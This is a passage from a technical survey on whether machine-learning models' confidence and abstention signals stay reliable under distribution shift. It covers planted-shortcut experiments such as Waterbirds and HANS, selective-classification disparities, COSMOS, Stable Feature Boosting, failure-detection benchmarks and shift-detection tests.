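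Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes. It abstains outside a trusted region of radius $\ln T$ around the central point. It divides the region into small cells and commits in each cell until it has evidence that the policy does harm there, then abstains in that cell permanently. Some trials go badly, but the limit on how fast rewards can fall bounds the losses. For a million steps the radius is about 14, so a single trial loses at most a little over $14L$, apart from noise.

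Liaw and Plaut bound the regret by the sum of two terms. The first covers losses inside the trusted region and is of the order of

$$T^{1-\frac{1}{n+2}}\,(\ln T)^{n+1}\,(\sigma^2+L),$$

where $n$ is again the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in the rewards. The second is $T$ times the probability that an input falls outside the region, since each abstention there forgoes a reward of at most 1. The sum is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but it promises little in practice. With one dimension, a million steps and all constants set to 1, the first term is about 1.9 million, while an agent that never acted would have a regret of at most one million. The bound beats permanent abstention only after roughly 25 million steps, and with more dimensions it takes far longer.

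The theorem also requires each input to be drawn independently from the same distribution. The agent's environment may differ from its training environment, but it must not change while the agent explores. Liaw and Plaut list this among the limits of their result, along with the need to know $L$ and the noise level in advance.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

The guarantees for agents depend above all on measuring distances exactly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which they call a major open problem. The effect of a measurement error depends on its kind. Suppose that the agent with a mentor sometimes measures a distance as half its true value. The loss from a mistake can then reach $2L\varepsilon$ instead of $L\varepsilon$, which changes the constants in the bound but not the rate. If the measurement can instead fall short by a fixed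 amount $e$, the loss can reach $L(\varepsilon+e)$. The proof shrinks $\varepsilon$ as $T$ grows, but $e$ stays fixed, so the bound no longer shows that the risk of catastrophe goes to zero. Measurement errors are worse without a mentor, because the agent may commit on a distant input that it has measured as near, and its loss then has no limit.

The distance between situations also has to reflect differences in their consequences. Plaut and colleagues discuss two spots on X-rays, one measuring 3 mm and the other 3.1 mm. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, local generalisation could fail for a description that recorded only size. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart. It would, but a description that separates situations whenever their consequences differ already contains much of what the agent was supposed to learn. They point out that the agent needs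 only the distance to its nearest stored example, not the description itself, but someone still has to supply a suitable distance. Comparing pixels can miss the differences that matter. A photograph of a table with a small vase is nearly identical, pixel by pixel, to one of a clear table, and in the video game CoinRun the change that matters is the position of a single coin.

In the synthetic version of the cow problem, the background features are much larger than the animal features, so a cow and a camel on the same grass are close together, while two cows on different ground are far apart. An agent that used this distance to decide when to ask for help would ask about a harmless change of background and miss an important change of animal.

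Distances in a network's own feature space may be better, but the network learned those features in the training environment too. The classifier that uses only the ground has no feature for the animal, so a camel on grass is at distance zero from the cows it was trained on. An agent that relied on this distance would not ask for help.

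## Experiments with planted shortcuts

The theorems do not cover how a trained network behaves when its shortcut fails, but experimenters can test this by planting a shortcut. They add a cue to the training data that usually agrees with the right answer, then test the model on data where the cue agrees less often or points to the wrong answer. Because they know where the shortcut holds, they can check whether a reliability signal falls where the shortcut fails. The design also works for agents. In CoinRun, for example, experimenters can put the coin at the end of every training level and move it during testing.

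### Coloured digits, waterbirds and word overlap

Arjovsky and colleagues introduced the coloured digits problem, and *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood, Singh and colleagues, 2023) describes it. A model has to classify a handwritten digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9). The experimenter flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that identifies every shape correctly is right only 75% of the time. The experimenter also colours each digit red or green so that, in training, colour predicts the label better than shape does. A model that maximises training accuracy will rely on colour, and it fails when the relationship between colour and label changes.

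Waterbirds is a collection of 11,788 composite pictures that show a waterbird or a landbird in front of water or land. In most of them, the background matches the bird. These pictures form two majority groups, and the mismatched pictures form two minority groups. A model's accuracy on the minority groups shows how much it relies on the background.

HANS tests for a shortcut that nobody planted. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced it in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* to test models that decide whether one sentence implies another. A model can correctly judge that "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge" by following a simple rule that a sentence implies any other sentence made only of its words. In MNLI, the standard training collection, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from templates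 so that the rule is right for half of them and wrong for the other half. For example, the rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", because the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

Four models that did well on ordinary MNLI questions, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, were nearly always right where the word-overlap rule works. Where it fails, their accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have scored 50%. Crowd workers found the questions fairly hard, averaging 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves, so they were not relying on word overlap.

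More recent language models also pick up such cues. *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement* (Singh, 2026) trained two small models to judge whether a film review was positive. In a chosen share of the training examples, negative reviews were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. As this share rose from 0 to 99%, the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B on unaltered reviews fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, about what guessing would give. Gemma 3 1B fell from 91.8% to 60.2%. With a different cue, the words "Speaker 1" or "Speaker 2" before each review, Gemma still scored 84.2% when 99% of the training examples contained the cue. The two cues predicted the label equally well, so predictive strength alone does not determine how much a model will rely on a cue.

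This is a student workshop paper on models with about a billion parameters, some of them trained on only 2,000 examples, so the size of the drops may not carry over to larger models. Both this study and HANS measure accuracy, but neither tests whether a user could have told from the model's confidence that its answers were unreliable.

### Why abstaining can widen the gap between groups

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, did test this. They let models abstain when confidence was low, on Waterbirds and on four collections in which earlier work had found a shortcut:

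| Task | Cue |
|---|---|
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | Gender |
| Toxicity of online comments | Mention of Christianity |
| Fluid around the lung in chest X-rays | A support device, such as a chest tube |
| Whether one sentence implies another (MNLI) | Negation words |

In all five collections, average accuracy on the answered cases rose as the models abstained more, but the group with the lowest accuracy often did not benefit. On the celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell because the model was more likely to be wrong on that group when it was confident. On Waterbirds, the comments and the X-rays, the worst group's accuracy sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. On the sentence pairs, answering only half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the second-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

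Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong, on a scale where an even guess has zero confidence. Raising the threshold makes the model abstain on the answers with margins closest to zero. In a group where the shortcut works, most margins are well above zero and the few errors tend to have low confidence, so abstaining removes a large share of them. In a group where the shortcut misleads, the model makes many errors with high confidence, so abstaining removes low-confidence correct answers and leaves those errors in place.

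Suppose that margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred at 1.5 in a large group and at −0.5 in a small group that makes up 5% of cases. Without abstention, the model is right 93% of the time in the large group and 31% in the small one. With a threshold of 1, accuracy rises to 99% in the large group and falls to 18% in the small one, while overall accuracy rises from 90% to 97%. Someone who saw only the overall figure would think abstention was working well. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions including the bell curve, raising the threshold steadily improves a group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or more, and steadily reduces it otherwise.

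Doctors often treat fluid around the lung with a chest tube, so a model trained to detect the fluid in X-rays can learn to look for the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. If the model classifies them as healthy with high confidence, referring only its uncertain cases to a doctor will not help them.

Jones and colleagues also tried group DRO, a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy on the worst group in every collection, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. However, group DRO needs a group label for every training example, so someone must already know what the shortcut is.

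### Choosing between a shortcut and a robust classifier

Training a model to avoid a shortcut can also make it less accurate on examples where the shortcut works. *Confidence-Based Model Selection* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared an ordinary Waterbirds classifier with a more robust one trained using JTT, a method that trains a model, finds the examples it gets wrong, and trains again with extra weight on those. The robust classifier was about 11 points more accurate on the minority groups, where the background doesn't match the bird, but about 4 points less accurate on the majority groups. The ordinary classifier is therefore more accurate overall when more than about 74% of the pictures have matching backgrounds.

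Chen and colleagues propose COSMOS, a method that picks a classifier for each kind of input without any labels from the new environment. It starts with several classifiers trained in different ways on the same data, and at least one of them relies on the shortcut more than the others.

COSMOS first makes the classifiers' confidence scores comparable. It divides each classifier's raw scores by a constant, the *temperature*, which makes its probabilities more or less extreme without changing its top answer. It uses held-out data from the training environment to find the temperature that minimises each classifier's calibration error. It then adjusts the classifiers so that their errors all roughly match the largest of these minimum errors. Without this step, the most overconfident classifier could win every comparison.

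Next, COSMOS sorts the unlabelled test inputs into clusters of about 50, according to the classifiers' outputs. It averages each classifier's confidence over each cluster, since confidence on a single input is noisy, and uses the most confident classifier for every input in that cluster. If the clusters roughly match the groups, the ordinary classifier should be more confident on birds with matching backgrounds, and the robust one on birds with mismatched backgrounds.

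Chen and colleagues measured *regret*, which here means how far a method's accuracy in a group falls below that of the best single classifier for that group. The table gives the average regret over groups, in percentage points. The best alternative was JTT on Waterbirds, another robust training method on CelebA (the celebrity photographs), and an average of the classifiers' raw scores on the other two datasets.

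| Collection | Ordinary training | Best alternative | COSMOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5.94 | 2.50 | 0.74 |
| CelebA | 16.00 | 6.00 | 1.50 |
| MetaShift (photographs) | 3.05 | 2.87 | 1.49 |
| MNLI | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract reports an improvement of 2 to 5%. The improvement over the best alternative is 1.4 to 4.5 points on the three image datasets. There is no improvement on MNLI, where the clusters did not match the groups. The clustering is needed, because when Chen and colleagues chose a classifier separately for each Waterbirds picture, regret was 2.81 points, the same as for averaging the scores.

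These figures probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Chen and colleagues used each group as a separate test set, so every cluster necessarily contained only one group. On average accuracy, which also covers test sets that mix the groups, COSMOS beat the best alternative by only about one point on each image collection.

COSMOS also assumes that only the mix of groups changes. Waterbirds on land may become more common, but they must look the same as before, and the overall share of waterbirds must not change. The shortcut classifier must also become less confident when the shortcut fails. The ordinary Waterbirds classifier was right on 76% of minority pictures, so it used the bird as well as the background, and a conflict between the two could lower its confidence. The cow classifier that uses only the ground would have a confidence of 0.95 in every cluster. COSMOS would therefore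 never choose a robust classifier with a constant, well-calibrated confidence of 0.9 over it, even on random backgrounds, where the cow classifier is right half the time.

### Relearning what the cue means

COSMOS can only choose among existing classifiers. If every bird in a new collection had the wrong background, the background would predict the bird perfectly in reverse, but none of the classifiers would have learned the reversed relationship. Eastwood and colleagues developed Stable Feature Boosting, which can relearn which class a cue indicates without labels from the new environment.

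The method divides input features into *stable* ones, whose relation to the answer is the same in every environment, and *unstable* ones, whose relation to the answer changes. In the coloured digits, shape is stable and colour is unstable. During training, the method compares several environments to learn a predictor that uses only stable features. In the new environment, this predictor gives every input a provisional label, and a second classifier learns to predict these labels from the unstable features alone.

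The provisional labels contain errors, so the second classifier underestimates how informative the cue is. Let $\hat{Y}$ be the provisional label, $Y$ the true one and $X_U$ the unstable cue, and let $\epsilon_0$ and $\epsilon_1$ be the shares of true 0s and true 1s that receive the right provisional label. The correction is

$$\Pr[Y=1 \mid X_U] = \frac{\Pr[\hat{Y}=1 \mid X_U] + \epsilon_0 - 1}{\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1-1}.$$

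Suppose that shape gives the right label 75% of the time in both classes, and that only 10% of red digits in the new environment are truly "high". Shape will then provisionally label 30% of red digits "high", 7.5% correctly and 22.5% by mistake. The formula recovers the true 10% from these provisional labels: $(0.30+0.75-1)/(0.75+0.75-1) = 0.10$. This requires no true labels, because a calibrated stable predictor's probabilities show how often its labels are right.

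The stable predictor only has to be slightly better than chance, so that $\epsilon_0+\epsilon_1$ is greater than 1. But a weak predictor needs far more unlabelled data. If it is right 51% of the time in each class, the denominator is 0.02, and any sampling error in the numerator becomes 50 times larger.

Finally, the method combines the two predictions by adding their log-odds, where $\text{logit}(p) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and subtracting the log-odds of the overall share of 1s:

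$$\text{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid X_S,X_U] = \text{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid X_S] + \text{logit}\Pr[Y=1\mid X_U] - \text{logit}\Pr[Y=1].$$

Here $X_S$ stands for the stable features. When the two classes are equally common, the last term is zero and the odds multiply. If the stable features give a probability of 0.7 and the cue gives 0.9, the odds are $\frac{7}{3}\times 9 = 21$, and the combined probability is about 0.95. If the cue has reversed and now gives 0.1, the odds are $\frac{7}{3}\times\frac{1}{9} \approx 0.26$, and the combined probability is about 0.21, but a model that still used the cue's old meaning would output about 0.95.

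Both formulas assume that the stable features and the cue are independent among inputs with the same true label. For the digits, shape must be equally misleading whether the digit is red or green. Eastwood and colleagues prove that this assumption cannot simply be dropped. In their example, the stable feature and the cue are independent coin flips. In one environment the label is 1 only when both are 1, and in another it is 1 only when the stable feature is 1 and the cue is 0. The unlabelled data and the stable feature's relation to the label are the same in both environments, but the cue has opposite meanings. As with the two kitchens, no method can tell the environments apart without further information.

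Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data in which the stable feature was right 75% of the time. The planted cue was right 95% and 70% of the time in the two training environments but only 10% of the time in the test environment. In the test environment, ordinary training reached 9.9% accuracy and the stable predictor alone reached 74.7%. Relearning the cue raised accuracy to 89.2%, close to the best possible 90%. The method still reached 88.6% on a second synthetic problem that violated the independence assumption. The violation may have been mild in the test environment, or the method may need only a weaker condition.

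The gains were smaller on natural images. On images of objects in four visual styles, such as photographs and sketches, adapting to the new style added 2 to 3 points. On medical images from Koh and colleagues' collection, Stable Feature Boosting did about as well as the other methods once all were properly tuned.

The method needs a predictor that stays accurate and calibrated in the new environment, which Eastwood and colleagues consider perhaps the greatest practical challenge. Suppose that shape also becomes misleading, and is right only 40% of the time, while 90% of red digits are truly high. The provisional labels would call 42% of red digits high. Correcting that figure as if shape were still right 75% of the time would give an estimate of 34% instead of 90%. The method would then treat red as a sign of a low digit, and the mistake might not be detectable from the unlabelled data.

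### Disagreement among several models

If nobody knows which features are stable, another option is to train several models and see where they disagree. Rejectron similarly looks for a rule that fits the training data but gives different answers on the test inputs. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann studied how shortcuts affect disagreement in a simple ensemble of three networks (*Trust Me, I Know the Way*, 2025).

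They measured disagreement as the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. Entropy measures uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and greatest when all classes are equally likely. If each of the three networks gives all its probability to a different class, the average prediction is split evenly between three classes while each individual prediction has zero entropy, so disagreement is as high as it can be. If all three networks give every class equal probability, disagreement is zero because their predictions are the same.

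Wimmer and colleagues trained networks to sort handwritten digits into three classes: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In some versions of the training data, the colour of the whole image indicated the class. They then tested the networks on uncoloured images of the digit 0, which belongs to none of the classes. When colour had matched the class in 95% or 100% of the training images, the networks made predictions with nearly full confidence but disagreed with each other on most test images. Without a colour cue in training, confidence and disagreement varied from image to image, and few images produced complete disagreement. Colouring a single pixel instead of the whole image had a similar but weaker effect.

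Disagreement can therefore reveal a problem that each network's own confidence does not show. But the test images had no colour, so the networks could not use the shortcut, and each may have compensated differently. A harder test would use colours that indicated the wrong class. If all three networks had learned the colour rule, they would probably give the same wrong answer. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that an ensemble gives no warning when every member has learned the same shortcut. In the version where a single pixel always identified the class, the networks began to agree again later in training.

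Other researchers, including Teney, Pagliardini, Scimeca and their colleagues, have tried to prevent this by training ensemble members to differ, using an added penalty or images from outside the training environment. Ambiguous data and other factors can also cause disagreement, so it is a reason to examine a case more closely but does not prove that a shortcut has failed.

### Cues that nobody has thought of

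All these experiments start from a cue that someone has already identified. Jones and colleagues chose collections in which earlier work had found shortcuts, and they needed to know the cue to define the groups. COSMOS does not use group labels, but Chen and colleagues needed them to show that it worked. Even if a method handles every planted cue, we cannot tell what share of unknown cues it would handle, because researchers plant cues that they can think of and manipulate, and these tend to be simple, such as a digit's colour.

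Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, criticise earlier work for assuming that shortcuts are few and either known in advance or easy to find. Their method searches a long list of candidates. In their main example, a model detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, and each training photograph is labelled with details such as the patient's age and sex and the type of camera. The method tests which of these variables are related to both the diagnosis and the image, after accounting for the others, and trains the model not to rely on those that are. This search is more systematic, but it can only find shortcuts on the list, so it would miss an invisible noise pattern that no listed variable tracks.

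Removing a known shortcut can also create a new one. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, most of the models they tested did very well on HANS. They then left some sentence types out of the added examples and tested BERT on those types. BERT handled some of them well, but it got every example wrong when a passive first sentence implied the second. The added examples still included many passive sentences that did not imply the second sentence, so BERT had probably learned that a passive sentence never implies the one that follows. McCoy and colleagues found this only because they had held back that sentence type for testing.

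## Benchmark tests of classifiers' confidence on shifted data

Benchmarks on shifted data replace planted shortcuts with more realistic changes, such as tissue slides from another hospital or questions from another source. Researchers often can't tell why a model makes mistakes on such data, but they can still check whether its confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong.

### Four kinds of score

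The MSP needs only one run of the classifier. An ensemble of $M$ networks, trained on the same data from different random starting points, averages their probabilities,

$$\hat p(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\hat p_m(y\mid x),$$

and uses the highest average as its score. If three networks give "cow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the average is 0.6, even though each network is at least 80% sure of its own answer. An ensemble costs $M$ times as much as a single network. One cheaper substitute is *dropout*, which runs one network many times and switches off a random selection of its units each time. Another, from Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, combines the predictions of copies of the network saved at different points in a single training run.

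A distance score measures how far an input lies from the training data in the network's feature space. The *Mahalanobis distance* from the features $z$ to the average $\mu_k$ of class $k$ is

$$\sqrt{(z-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k)},$$

where $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary within classes. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training examples vary little. The score is the distance to the nearest class. Other versions use the distance to the nearest individual training examples.

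A *correctness predictor* is a second model that learns to predict whether the first one is right. Its training examples need known answers and should not come from the first model's training data, where models tend to make unusually few errors. The predictor can use any information about the input or the first model's output, so it can correct for patterns that the MSP does not capture.

Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that recalibrating a score changes which cases a model answers at a given coverage only if it changes how the cases rank. Temperature scaling can change the ranking slightly. Suppose a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for one picture, and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for another. A temperature of 2 takes the square root of each probability and rescales the results to add up to one.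 The first picture's top probability falls to 0.46 while the second's stays at 0.5, so their order reverses. In Rabanser and Papernot's tests on small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely improved selective prediction. An ensemble of five networks improved selective prediction the most.

### Questions from an unseen source

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) reports an early test of a correctness predictor on shifted data. The base model was a version of BERT trained on SQuAD, a collection of questions about passages of text. The model answers each question by selecting words from the passage. Each experiment used two of five other collections, which included trivia questions and questions about news articles. One served as a known foreign source and the other as an unseen one, which gives 20 combinations.

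The correctness predictor, called a calibrator, was a random forest, a large set of decision trees whose outputs are combined. Its only inputs were the lengths of the passage and the answer, and the base model's five highest probabilities. It was trained on 1,600 SQuAD questions that were not in the base model's training data and 1,600 questions from the known foreign source. Each test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from the unseen source. The table shows the share of questions that each method could answer at a given accuracy, averaged over the 20 combinations.

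| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| MSP, with the known foreign source added to the base model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known foreign source | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
| Perfect ranking of the base model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

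At 80% accuracy, the calibrator answered 7.8 percentage points more of the questions than the MSP did. A calibrator trained on SQuAD alone provided 5.4 of those points, so a learned signal carried over to unseen sources. Adding training data from a known foreign source, different from the one tested, provided the other 2.4. The calibrator still closed less than a third of the gap between the MSP and a perfect ranking. Averaging dropout runs without a calibrator did slightly better, but took 30 times the computation.

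The result is harder to interpret because half of each test came from SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues found that the MSP was too high on out-of-domain questions compared with SQuAD questions. A calibrator could therefore gain coverage by recognising out-of-domain questions, perhaps from the length of the passage, and trusting all the answers to them less. This would be useful, but it would not help anyone decide which of those answers to believe.

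### Whether newer scores beat the MSP

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared confidence scores from several research fields using the same tests on six image datasets. The shifts included new hospitals and camera locations, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes, artificial corruptions and entirely new classes. Earlier studies had mostly tested out-of-distribution detectors on images of new classes, and error detectors on new images from the training environment.

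They compared methods by their average risk over all levels of coverage, the *AURC* (area under the risk–coverage curve). No newer score beat the MSP across the whole range of shifts. Either the plain MSP or its average over 50 dropout runs was best or close to best on every kind of test except those with new classes. The table compares the AURCs, in percent, of the MSP and the Mahalanobis distance for a vision transformer. Lower is better.

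| Test pictures | MSP | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Camera traps, new locations | 7.1 | 17.0 |
| Objects and animals, new subtypes | 10.5 | 15.9 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.3 | 9.5 |
| Small photographs, artificial corruptions | 6.9 | 8.3 |
| Camera traps, new classes | 26.7 | 36.0 |
| House numbers, new digits | 14.7 | 12.4 |

Distance from the training data did worse on every shift that kept the same classes. A likely reason is that a blurred picture or a new camera moves an input away from that data without necessarily causing an error. Distance did better on several, but not all, of the tests with new classes, where any answer the classifier gives is wrong.

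Jaeger and colleagues also tested ConfidNet, a correctness predictor that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the right class. With an ordinary convolutional network, its AURC on slides from the new hospital was 13.2%, compared with 14.3% for the MSP, although results on those slides varied a lot between training runs. For camera traps at new locations, its AURC was 14.4%, about twice the MSP's 7.0%. ConfidNet learned only from the training environment, unlike Kamath and colleagues' best calibrator. That cannot fully explain why the two studies' predictors compared differently with the MSP, because the calibrator that Kamath and colleagues trained only on SQuAD also beat it. The studies also used different tasks and gave their predictors different inputs.

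Which method looks better also depends on the measure. ConfidNet's developers reported that it achieved a higher AUROC than dropout, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this result. However, dropout made the classifier more accurate, leaving fewer errors to detect. On the collection of small photographs in 100 classes, dropout had the better (lower) AURC, 6.7% against 7.3%. A method that changes the classifier also changes which cases count as errors, so it could even raise its AUROC by adding easily detected errors.

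Rounding error also put the MSP at a disadvantage in earlier comparisons. Vision transformers are often so confident that the top probability rounds to exactly 1, so those cases can't be ranked against each other. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this affected 82% of the test images in one dataset. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the MSP's AUROC on that dataset from 0.86 to 0.95. Some published improvements over the MSP may therefore be due to this rounding.

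### Comparing confidence with a perfect ranking

A classifier that is less accurate in a new environment will make more errors at high coverage even if its confidence ranks the answers perfectly. Rabanser and Papernot separate this loss from the loss due to imperfect selection. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, a perfect ranking would give it an accuracy at coverage $c$ of

$$\text{ideal}(c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a,\\ a/c & \text{if } c>a.\end{cases}$$

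The *selective classification gap* is this ideal minus the accuracy the model reaches. For example, the cow classifier's confidence is constant, so the pictures it answers are selected at random. At 50% coverage, its gap is 5 points in its home environment and 50 points on random backgrounds.

Rabanser and Papernot measured the gap on small photographs with increasingly severe corruptions, and on tissue slides from a hospital not in the training data. Performance fell further below the ideal curve as the corruption grew, and it also fell on the new hospital's slides. Poor ranking can cause a gap, but so can ambiguous pictures, because no score can predict which of those the classifier will happen to get right.

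Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured a similar decline on satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn a picture into features. They added artificial clouds, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images at five levels of severity. With clouds, average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at level 3 and 15% at level 5. As severity rose, the gain in accuracy from abstaining on the least confident 10% of images fell to zero, and to slightly below zero for a few encoders.

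Lower accuracy itself accounts for part of this fall. Abstaining on 10% of images can raise an accuracy of 84% to at most $0.84/0.9$, or 93.3%, a gain of 9.3 points. At an accuracy of 15%, even a perfect ranking would gain only 1.7 points, because most of the remaining answers would still be wrong. A gain close to zero therefore does not prove that confidence has become useless.

The *excess AURC*, which is the AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking, gives a clearer picture. Under clouds, it rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at level 3 and 0.201 at level 5. For comparison, a score with no information has an error rate of $1-a$ at every coverage, so its excess is

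$$(1-a)-\int_a^1\Big(1-\frac{a}{c}\Big)\,dc=-a\ln a.$$

Uninformative confidence would give an excess of about 0.15 at an accuracy of 84%, 0.37 at 34% and 0.28 at 15%. The measured excess was 26% of that value on clean images, 51% at level 3 and 71% at level 5. These percentages are approximate because the accuracies are averages over many encoders and datasets. They suggest that confidence lost most, but not all, of its usefulness under heavy cloud.

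The remaining errors are hard to remove because many are made with high confidence, and a confidence threshold would miss those. Lehmann and colleagues counted wrong answers with a confidence above 0.9 on images whose features the corruption had shifted more than usual. These made up about 14% of images for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial pictures, and about 6% for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. The shift in features might reveal such errors, but Lehmann and colleagues leave open whether signals of this kind would improve calibration.

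Their attempts to correct the classifiers' confidence had limited success. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images left the satellite-pretrained encoders with an average calibration error of 0.40 under level-3 clouds. Switching to a Gaussian process classifier roughly halved calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Choosing an encoder that was well calibrated on clean images would not have helped either, because the encoders' calibration rankings on clean images and under level-3 clouds were almost uncorrelated.

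### Certifying a threshold in advance

Before a system goes into use, someone has to choose a threshold without labelled cases from the environments where it will be used. Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *SHIFT-JEV*, using language models that choose from a list of options and give each one a probability. They fine-tuned two models, with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, on four tasks, such as identifying the topic of a news story. They then tested both models in nine shifted environments, including one where they sorted bank customers' messages into 77 categories.

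The correctness predictor is a logistic regression. Its simplest form uses the top probability, the margin over the runner-up, the spread of the probabilities and the number of options. It was trained on the original tasks and on two others that served as examples of shifted data.

An earlier version of the reliability signal also used an input's distance from the training data. It learned from the practice shifts that distant inputs tend to get wrong answers. This shortcut worked for tasks with many options, such as the bank messages. It failed on a set of easy requests that were far from the training data, and on general-knowledge questions that resembled the training data but received confident wrong answers. Including distance raised the number of tests in which the error rate exceeded its target from 16 to 20 for the smaller model and from 9 to 19 for the larger one, out of 81 each.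 Distance alone ranked errors little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50.

Saeed and colleagues set a threshold with a procedure called Learn-then-Test. They split the labelled calibration data in half, using one half to train the predictor and propose thresholds, and the other to test those thresholds one at a time, from strictest to most permissive. For each threshold, they count the errors among the answered cases and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate that holds with 90% confidence. A threshold passes if this limit is below the target. They stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

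Suppose the target is a 10% error rate and the system answers 100 of the test cases at a given threshold. The threshold passes only if the system makes five errors or fewer. If the system makes no errors, the threshold still needs at least 22 answered cases to pass, because a system that was wrong 10% of the time would get 21 in a row right with probability $0.9^{21}\approx 0.11$.

Testing several thresholds does not weaken the guarantee. The procedure can select a threshold whose true error rate is above the target only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which happens at most 10% of the time.

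The guarantee, like conformal prediction's, holds only if the new cases come from the same environment as the calibration cases. Saeed and colleagues therefore claim no guarantee for unseen environments and instead report how often the error rate exceeded the target. The table gives their results for a 10% target, from nine environments and three training runs per model. They applied the same certification procedure to the MSP and the learned score.

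| Model and method | Tests above target | Average coverage | Average error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, MSP | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 16.0% |
| 0.6 billion, learned score | 5 of 27 | 37.9% | 6.4% |
| 0.6 billion, conformal sets | 14 of 27 | 53.6% | 24.5% |
| 4 billion, MSP | 5 of 27 | 55.5% | 7.7% |
| 4 billion, learned score | 3 of 27 | 55.8% | 4.8% |
| 4 billion, conformal sets | 9 of 27 | 73.8% | 12.1% |

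The learned score did not rank answers noticeably better than the MSP. On the smaller model, its average AURC was 0.228, compared with 0.229 for the MSP. However, a single threshold on the learned score worked in more environments. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a fixed threshold on the MSP transfers badly between tasks with very different numbers of options, whereas the learned score takes the number of options into account.

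No threshold could have made the smaller model useful on the bank messages. Both there and on a set of financial news, even the most confident 5% of its answers were wrong 30% to 60% of the time. The learned approach also depended on the fine-tuning. On the original 4-billion-parameter model, the full system could not certify any threshold for a 10% target, while the MSP answered 52.6% of the shifted cases and stayed within the target in every environment.

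### Detecting a changed environment from a batch

Detectron, which Ginsberg and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns the idea behind Rejectron into a statistical test for ordinary classifiers. It needs the original training data and a batch of unlabelled inputs from the new environment, and works as follows:

1. Take the classifier in use and set aside some data from its training environment.
2. Train another classifier to agree with it on the training data but disagree with it on the new batch. Agreement gets much more weight, so the new classifier disagrees only where the training data lets it.
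3. Repeat this for the inputs on which the classifiers still agree, and record the share of the batch on which any disagreement appeared.
4. Carry out the same steps on many batches of the same size from the data set aside, to find out how much disagreement is normal.
5. Raise an alarm if the new batch produced more disagreement than, say, 95% of the normal batches.

Suppose the new classifiers disagree with the original on 9 of 20 new pictures, when only one normal batch in a hundred produces more than 4 disagreements. The training data then constrains the answers to the new pictures less than usual. This makes the test more relevant to errors than a test for any change, since a harmless change in brightness need not make disagreement easier. An alarm does not prove that the original classifier is wrong, because it may have learned the right rule. The test also cannot detect a change in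 the right answers to familiar inputs, and it requires training new classifiers for every batch.

Saeed and colleagues used simulated streams of decisions to test monitors that need fewer resources. When only the mix of news topics changed, monitors that tracked confidence or distance raised an alarm in at most 1% of streams. Another monitor compared the frequencies of the model's recent answers with the usual ones. It raised an alarm in 95% of streams for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 cases, and did not need to be given the correct answers. However, the smaller model still classified about 90% of the shifted news stories correctly, so an alarm did not mean that most of its answers had become unreliable.

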